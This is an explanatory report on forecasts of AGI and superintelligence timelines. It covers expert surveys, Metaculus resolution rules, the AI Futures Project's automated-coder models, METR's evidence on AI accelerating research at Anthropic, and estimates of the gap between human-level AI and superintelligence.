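The panelists were also predicting when a panel of experts would vote that AGI had arrived, which may not be the year it arrives. The institute asks about a vote because experts may never agree on whether AGI has arrived, whereas anyone can count votes. If a system met the definition in 2045, researchers might need years to check that it outperforms strong professionals in every occupation, and some would keep finding exceptions. The panel could also be too easily impressed and vote yes too soon. A late vote seems more likely with such a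 demanding definition, in which case the experts' date for the technology itself would be somewhat earlier than 2050. The panel's surveys are due to end in 2028, so there may be no panel left to vote by 2050, and in practice panelists were guessing what people like themselves would say.

The LEAP experts' date still looks cautious compared with ESPAI's. ESPAI's respondents gave 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. LEAP's definition of AGI should be easier to meet in most respects, because it excludes physical work, requires success at only 90% of tasks and allows a cost five times that of a person. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress, yet they gave 2050, or about 2057 without the condition.

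The experts' median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks is 2030, twenty years before their conditional date for AGI. They must think either that most other office work is much harder to automate than programming, or that something other than a lack of skill at self-contained tasks will hold AI back.

### Later waves and the "rapid" scenario

The institute has since published two more waves, but neither report gives a new date for AGI. Panelists said what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

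Wave 9 covered risks and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These estimates don't measure how likely experts think rapid progress is.

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, gives a better picture of how much experts think very capable AI would change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects that if AI progress is rapid, rich economies will grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, and American life expectancy will reach 95 by 2100. The typical LEAP expert imagines that twenty years after AI surpasses the best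 humans at everything, the world will be a healthier, richer version of the present, and gives only a 10% chance of growth reaching 10% a year. Either these experts don't expect superintelligence to follow, or they think that laws, hospitals and factories would limit what it could do.

### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% slow. The institute then reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompete any software engineer and develop cancer cures on its own.

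A share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out its effect. It takes three separate questions to see what went wrong:

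- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid"?

Panelists received the third question, but the institute's report was worded as if they had answered the first, and a footnote described something like the second.

The answers to all three can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of picking it by mistake if progress isn't. The overall chance that the panel picks "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

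For the third question, the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose the same forecaster expects about 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 20% otherwise. LEAP penalises the squared error, so the best answer is the average of these two percentages, weighted by the probability of each outcome, which is 35%. If LEAP penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected in the more likely outcome.

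Running the calculation backwards shows how little the published figure reveals. If p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the predicted share, and h and f are the shares expected when progress is and isn't rapid, then

p = (a − f) ÷ (h − f).

If 85% of panelists would call progress rapid when it was, and 20% would call it rapid when it wasn't, the 23% figure implies only about a 5% chance of rapid progress. If just 5% would call it rapid when it wasn't, the implied chance is about 23%. It rises to 33% if, in addition, only 60% would call it rapid when it was, because many would remain unconvinced. The same 23% could therefore mean that experts consider rapid progress very unlikely or that they give it a one-in-three chance.

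Many panelists probably didn't do any of this. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. If everyone had misread it as the first question, the institute's original wording would have been right by accident.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended the design by arguing that a prediction about votes can be scored, unlike a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that predicting the panel's view separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what everyone else will conclude. That is a good reason to include such a question, but a single answer can't separate the two. One person might say 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because they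 expect the panel to vote at random. titotal suggests also asking for the probability of rapid progress, which would have avoided the problem.

Bouchard also objects that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, so some of the 28% for slow progress may reflect expectations of hardly any progress. The objection is fair for robots but weaker for software, where AI already finishes tasks that take a person a week.

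### What are the rules on Metaculus?

Metaculus gives two different dates for AGI because it has two questions with different resolution rules, the written conditions that decide when a forecast has come true. A third question covers superintelligence. These are the latest figures from Metaculus, from the second half of 2026:

| Milestone | What has to happen | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast |
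| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak AGI | One system passes a set of tests that are easy for a typical graduate | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| AGI | One system passes a harder set, including a two-hour Turing test and building a model | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Superintelligence | Counted in months from weak AGI | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 months |

The tests for weak AGI include solving the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A single system has to pass all the tests. The rules, which Matuschak quotes in his notes, also require the system to be able to explain its reasoning, to rule out a maths program and a game-playing program that have simply been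 joined together.

Barnett (2020) wrote the site's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Judges spend two hours trying to expose the machine and can use text, images and audio. The system must also answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and physically assemble a model from instructions. Manifold, another forecasting site, copies these rules in its own *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A system qualifies if its developers demonstrate it, if they credibly state that it would pass, or if a small committee votes that it would.

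Passing these tests falls far short of matching strong professionals in every office job, as LEAP's definition requires. Sarma and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with forecasting platforms. Platforms need conditions that somebody can check, and these are narrower than what people mean by AGI and therefore easier to meet. That probably explains much of the twenty-year gap between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts. The forecasters also differ, since Metaculus users choose to take part and may be unusually keen on technology.

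A precise rule can also delay when a milestone counts as reached. In early 2023, Metaculus users expected weak AGI in January 2026. The question was still open after that month, though by then AI could do far harder things than the SAT, one of the required tests. Presumably nobody had put one system through all the required tests. If so, the forecast now depends partly on when someone does.

Metaculus's AGI date has moved a lot, in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that the median was about 2070 in 2020. It was August 2032 in December 2023, April 2030 in February 2025 and October 2033 in October 2025, and it later moved back to November 2030. Because the forecast shifted about three years in each direction in less than two years, it is hard to treat any one reading as precise.

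The latest Metaculus forecast puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at roughly 40%, so Kurzweil's date is close to the middle of the forecast. This is much more favorable to his prediction than LEAP's forecast, but Metaculus's conditions for AGI are easier to meet than most of his own definitions.

Manifold's figure for the same question was 2036 in April 2026. This is an average over all possible dates, not a median, so the two sites' forecasts may be closer than they look. Manifold's market was also small, so a few traders could have moved the figure.

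### Superintelligence before AGI?

In December 2023, Metaculus users appeared to expect superintelligence almost four years before AGI. The Sentience Institute noticed this when it compared the site's forecasts with its own survey. Users put weak AGI in October 2026 and superintelligence two years after that, but AGI not until August 2032. Adding up later forecasts in the same way, including the 32.6 months that appeared in October 2025 on casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, gives the same strange order:

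| Date of the forecast | Weak AGI | Superintelligence, by addition | AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | October 2026 | October 2028 | August 2032 |
| October 2025 | September 2027 | June 2030 | October 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | January 2030 | November 2030 |

Forecasts on Metaculus can put superintelligence before AGI because the questions use different tests. The wait for superintelligence is counted from when a system passes the easier tests, so an earlier date for those tests also brings superintelligence forward. The AGI question requires a robot that can build a physical model. A program could outthink everyone alive and still not count as AGI because it couldn't do that task, so forecasters don't have to believe that a machine can be superintelligent without being generally intelligent.

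Adding the medians is also unreliable, because the median of a total generally isn't the sum of the medians. Suppose two independent waits, one after the other, are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 12 years. Each has a median of 2 years, and those medians add up to 4. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24, and their median is 13, because a long wait in either stage makes the total long.

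Metaculus's forecasts are lopsided in the same way, though less extremely. A rough calculation from the latest quartiles, treating the two waits as unrelated, puts the median for superintelligence around the end of 2031, about a year after AGI. If a longer wait for AGI usually means a longer wait afterwards, the median moves earlier, towards January 2030. The addition may therefore explain all of the strange order in 2026. It probably also explains part of the much larger gap in 2023, but the rules must explain some of it.

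The claim attributed to Kurzweil would also put superintelligence at the end of 2031, five years from now. The agreement is weak evidence, because only 357 people had forecast the wait, compared with about 1,900 for AGI, and the middle half of their combined forecast runs from under nine months to almost ten years.

### Does anyone gain from being right about 2050?

Forecasting sites work well on questions about next month's election partly because everyone soon finds out who was right, but Metaculus has scheduled its AGI question to close on 24 December 2199. Its users mostly compete for points and reputation, and the Sentience Institute doubts whether they have a clear incentive to be accurate. Many of them no doubt try hard anyway, out of interest or pride, but someone who enters a careless date for AGI may never be penalized for it.

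Real money doesn't solve the problem, because a bet on a distant event ties up the stake. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 in 2050 if AGI hasn't arrived. A sceptic who thinks the chance of that is 60% can expect a profit of 20%, but over 24 years this comes to less than 0.8% a year, which is worse than a savings account. A believer gets paid as soon as AGI arrives, which could be soon, so prices may lean towards early dates. But believers may also expect money to matter much less once machines do all the work, which could push prices the other way. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies might want to move the price for their own reasons, and that this is cheapest in a market with few traders.

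LEAP scores its panelists on near-term questions to judge whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. This gives them a reason to be careful now, but it assumes that people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark results are also good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters earned that title through accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, and they have underestimated recent AI progress at least as badly as any other group, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

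The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They are cheap enough to run on thousands of questions, and their forecasts don't require anyone to tie up money until 2050. But researchers don't yet know how much of that accuracy carries over to unusual questions, including conditional ones, and the systems' skill at predicting when AGI will arrive is as untested as everyone else's.

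## Why do some forecasters and laboratory leaders expect it before 2030?

Some forecasters and laboratory leaders expect superintelligence before 2030 mainly because AI already does part of the work of building better AI, and they think it will soon do nearly all of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, give median dates between May and November 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. Their argument is much stronger than in 2025, but its most important new evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which has kept most of it secret.

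### From automated coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI takes over the programming at an AI company. This stage ends when the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, a milestone called the "automated coder". In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the judgment to pick experiments worth running. In the third, it improves itself with little human help. The model's dates start from what AI systems can already do, whereas Kurzweil's start from the price of hardware.

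The first version of the model relied on METR's time horizons, combined with a doubling time and a guess at how long a task an automated coder would have to manage. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gives the group's earliest dates, used a doubling time of four months and a task that would take a human a year, at an 80% success rate. The record at that success rate was then about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the time horizon had to grow about 1,300-fold, which is a little over ten doublings and at that pace takes until late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, presumably because he expects the doublings to get faster.

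*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two big weaknesses in the method. One is the expected speedup in the trend, because people disagree strongly about its size and their dates differ enormously as a result. The other is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

In August the group therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1. The wait for an automated coder is then

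wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, ending in May 2028. Putting other estimates of today's uplift into the same formula shows how much depends on it:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the estimate | Automated coder arrives |
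| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study of programmers | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Even the lowest estimate pushes the forecast for the automated coder back by only two years. The doubling time matters more. If it is ten months instead of five and Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, the forecast is early 2030.

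The doubling time is also harder to check, since it comes largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, whose average estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues correctly point out that a constant bias wouldn't affect the trend much, but the bias may well have grown as staff became more impressed with the models. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and considered a similar survey weak evidence about risk. METR cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, as well as its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

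### How the dates moved

The group is best known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028, and other members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement by one of its authors, suggests reading it as a fast scenario at roughly the 80th percentile.

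| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | May to November 2027 | May to November 2027 |

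The later dates published in January 2026 came from the rebuilt model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous one, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming. Several newspapers reported a dramatic retreat, but according to Longterm Wiki, they exaggerated the change by comparing the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one.

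The uncertainty around the medians was enormous. In January, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for superintelligence was 2027 and his 90th was 2195. Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Even Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, saw a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195 or never. Such a forecast is compatible with almost anything that could happen in the next few decades, but it's still useful for planning because it puts a substantial probability on the next few years.

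Forecast dates began moving earlier again in the spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. METR had revised its time horizons, and newly tested models continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change was a judgment about what the measurements mean, and someone less impressed by the model could reasonably have kept the three-year requirement.

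The August changes were smaller, and the three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The November revision is much larger than it looks in the table because it concerns a harder milestone. In August, Lifland gave even odds of an automated coder by January 2030. In November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, at least two years before that date.

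### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train its models did not explain why Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

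Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches a doubling in which AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress requires AI to help researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using the example of a doubling. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add up. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra's final estimate is that they have to improve two to three times as fast.

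Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computers to run experiments on. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour, and Cotra's range becomes four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out faster, so sustaining the new pace takes even more labour. Her final guess is about ten times, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

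The calculation is very sensitive to the equal-weights assumption, so the agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks. If labour's exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed of discovery takes about 5 times the labour, and if it is 0.3, it takes 39 times. The result also fits badly with the evidence the AI Futures Project used in August, which included a private estimate that AI was making AI researchers only 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better than what outsiders had seen, but an increase from 1.7 to 10 in a few months would be very surprising, so one of the two estimates is probably far off.

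METR's own figure is also uncertain. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. By the same arithmetic as before, 1.4 would leave a speed-up of only about 1.3 due to AI. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't resolve these uncertainties, since Anthropic removed information that it thought could help competitors. Full access might not resolve them either, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers remain very unsure how to combine it.

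### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
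| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent. Almost all of them use Anthropic's data, and two use its staff's estimates of their own productivity, so a mistake in those numbers would move several dates at once. Most also leave out the extra acceleration that further automation would bring, which would make the dates too late if everything else were right.

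The last method keeps only the runs that match the evidence, and these are a small and unusual minority. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Evidence this surprising could mean that the model is wrong or that the evidence itself is. METR's range extends down to almost no acceleration, so it seems sensible to discount the 1.7 modestly before using it to select runs.

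The authors published five days after METR did, and they admit that the modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. They also warn that the public evidence is inadequate. Their investigation of why the August model failed reached no firm conclusions. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but they are urging companies to slow it. If companies do so, the dates will be too early even if the model is right.

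Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, though mostly by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. He also thinks many people are revising their dates now because they didn't believe what the companies were already reporting. Since many of them are reacting to the same METR report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

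### What laboratory leaders predict

The heads of the leading laboratories have given early dates for years, usually for AGI and seldom for superintelligence:

| Leader | Statement made | Milestone | Date implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AGI, with no definition given | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI that could surpass human intelligence | 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By April 2025 | AGI | By 2030 |
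| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028, with a chance of about 65% |

Musk's date is the "two years" that Kurzweil quoted in his 2024 interviews. Amodei's comes from a Wall Street Journal item cited in *AI 2027*, where Kokotajlo and colleagues also note that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all predicted AGI within five years. Altman had written by then that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he gave no date for it.

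The two most recent forecasts come from co-founders of the same laboratory, but they use different definitions of AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. His standard is demanding. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Legg's "minimal AGI" is much less demanding, roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) describes his 65% estimate as provisional.

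The obvious reason to discount all the leaders' predictions is that a company that expects to build AGI soon finds it easier to attract investors and staff than one that expects to build it in 2050. But the leaders also know things that outsiders don't, such as how good the unreleased models are. In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues give a reason to consider insiders' predictions that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. If nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wasn't coming, so the fact that some insiders do expect it must be some evidence, though not much, that it is. They add that many other researchers expect it later.

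A company's written statements deserve more weight than its head's remarks on a podcast. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic had an interest in impressing investors, but false statements in such a filing can lead to lawsuits, and the threshold is part of a safety policy, so admitting to meeting it has drawbacks for the company. METR reached a similar conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the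 company's early-warning threshold.

### Why others expect it later

Not all researchers at leading labs expect early dates. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in November. They disagreed mainly about whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

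The disagreement is mainly about what researchers call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company's computers are fixed and its data roughly so, but better AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo expects this loop to improve AI a great deal before it stalls. Erdil accepts that it might, and that it could then produce ten years of progress in six months, but he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it will.

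Erdil's forecast is unusual because it assigns a higher yearly probability to the period before 2029 than to the twelve years after it. A 20% chance by the end of 2028 and a median of 2040 leave about 30% for 2029 to 2040, or 2.5% a year, compared with about 10% a year before that. (This is only rough, because the two forecasts are for slightly different milestones.) Erdil is therefore worried about the next two years even though his median is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

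Google's own account has supported the sceptics, at least until recently. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, includes the heading "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work but humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It adds that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

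Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that does so alone. The help may also have grown during those weeks. Still, a company has reasons to play down acceleration in a safety report and emphasize it in an interview about new products, and neither statement includes enough data to show how much of the difference is real.

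Google and METR could also both be right, because they describe different companies. If Anthropic has sped up and Google hasn't, the Google result gives little reason to expect the first superhuman AI researcher later, because only one company has to build it. The result does suggest that having AI write the code isn't enough to speed a company up.

A direct test of AI's research ability gives a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, in which AI agents try to discover a machine-learning technique that matches one from a recent human paper they haven't seen. The human technique teaches a model from its own previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is the best public evidence that AI's research taste is well behind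 its coding. But the test covers only one technique and compares the agents with a published success, and most human teams given the same budget might not have reached 15% either.

These findings are fairly consistent if AI now does much of the programming and runs many of the experiments while people still supply most of the good ideas. In that case, Anthropic could have doubled its pace without being close to having a superhuman AI researcher.

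### What would separate the two sides?

What happens by the end of 2028 will be only limited evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's, or the reverse. If Kokotajlo's "over 50%" is read as 55%, he gave the arrival of AI more competent than any expert by then 2.75 times the probability that Erdil did, since Erdil gave it 20%. If it doesn't arrive, Erdil will have given the actual outcome 80% and Kokotajlo 45%, a ratio of less than 2. Someone who began undecided between them should still take both seriously in 2029.

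The pace of progress in 2027 would be much better evidence, if someone outside the companies measured it and subtracted the effect of extra computers. If the software-only loop is strong, Anthropic's twofold acceleration should become threefold or fourfold while its computing grows at the usual rate. If the pace stays near double as AI does more of the work, then new ideas are getting harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them, and Erdil's view would look right. InnovationEval could provide public evidence sooner. Agents that repeatedly matched the full gains of human papers they had not seen, on several techniques and at a reasonable cost, would have the skill that the short forecasts assume will arrive in 2027.

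## How long would superintelligence take to follow human-level AI?

Estimates of the gap run from a few months to several decades. AI researchers' survey answers imply about 20 to 25 years, while the AI Futures Project's two main forecasters expect one or two years, counting from the full automation of programming. Most surveys ask only about human-level AI, so anyone using them to date superintelligence has to add an estimate of the gap. Its length depends mainly on whether AI systems that do AI research can improve their own software faster than further improvements get harder to find.

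### Good's argument

The case for a short gap goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

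The argument starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, which is already a superintelligence, so it can't settle how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be. Müller and Bostrom describe the relevant version, in which people build a machine of roughly human ability, that machine creates a more intelligent one, and so on. For this to work, the first machine only has to match people at AI research.

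"Unquestionably" was also too strong. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take longer to design. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what else it takes, using an equation that economists developed for the growth of ideas. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power C, its AI does C × A units of research labour, and efficiency grows at the rate

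dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero because the easy discoveries run out. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so the doublings keep getting faster if λ is larger than β and slow down if λ is smaller.

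Suppose that superintelligence is ten doublings beyond human-level AI, a number invented for the example, and that the first doubling takes a year:

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 times as long | 3.2 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 26 years |

The shortest and longest of these use estimates from the same group. In the model behind *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the median case of the model that replaced it, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only AI's judgment about research is improving. (These are doublings of the factor by which AI speeds up research, but the arithmetic is the same.) The doublings still got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations. So the group's revisions over one year lengthened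 the gap from three years to 26, before any allowance for extra computers.

### What the surveys say about the gap

Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that HLMI exists and to give the chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. ESPAI has a similar question about AI that is "vastly better than humans across all professions". These are the median answers:

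| Who answered | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10% | 75% |
| Participants at AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophers and theorists of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

If the chance rises in a straight line between the two points, it reaches 50% after about 19 years for Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and 24 years for ESPAI's later rounds. Müller and Bostrom summarise their result by saying that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. The AGI enthusiasts, the largest group, did expect this, but the most-cited authors thought it no more likely than not. The average probability given for superintelligence within 30 years was 62%, well below the median of 75%, because some people gave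 very low figures.

ESPAI's respondents should have expected a shorter wait than Müller and Bostrom's, because ESPAI's definition of HLMI is much harder to meet and so closer to superintelligence. They still gave lower chances of superintelligence following within a given time, perhaps because surpassing humans in "all professions" is harder than doing so in "most". Between 2022 and 2023, their date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, perhaps because of ChatGPT, but their views on how long superintelligence would take to follow did not change.

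In the 2023 round, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance for thirty years after. Grace and colleagues also presented a version of Good's argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

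Twenty-five years of progress at ten times today's pace would equal 250 years at today's pace. Someone who fully believed the argument should therefore be almost certain of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. The 60% that respondents gave makes more sense as a mixture of that belief and serious doubt, as "about an even chance" also suggests.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter wait, with a median of 28 months. Their disagreement with the researchers is even larger than this suggests, because the forecasters are counting from weak AGI, which is far easier to reach than HLMI and so should come longer before superintelligence.

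### Combining the two estimates

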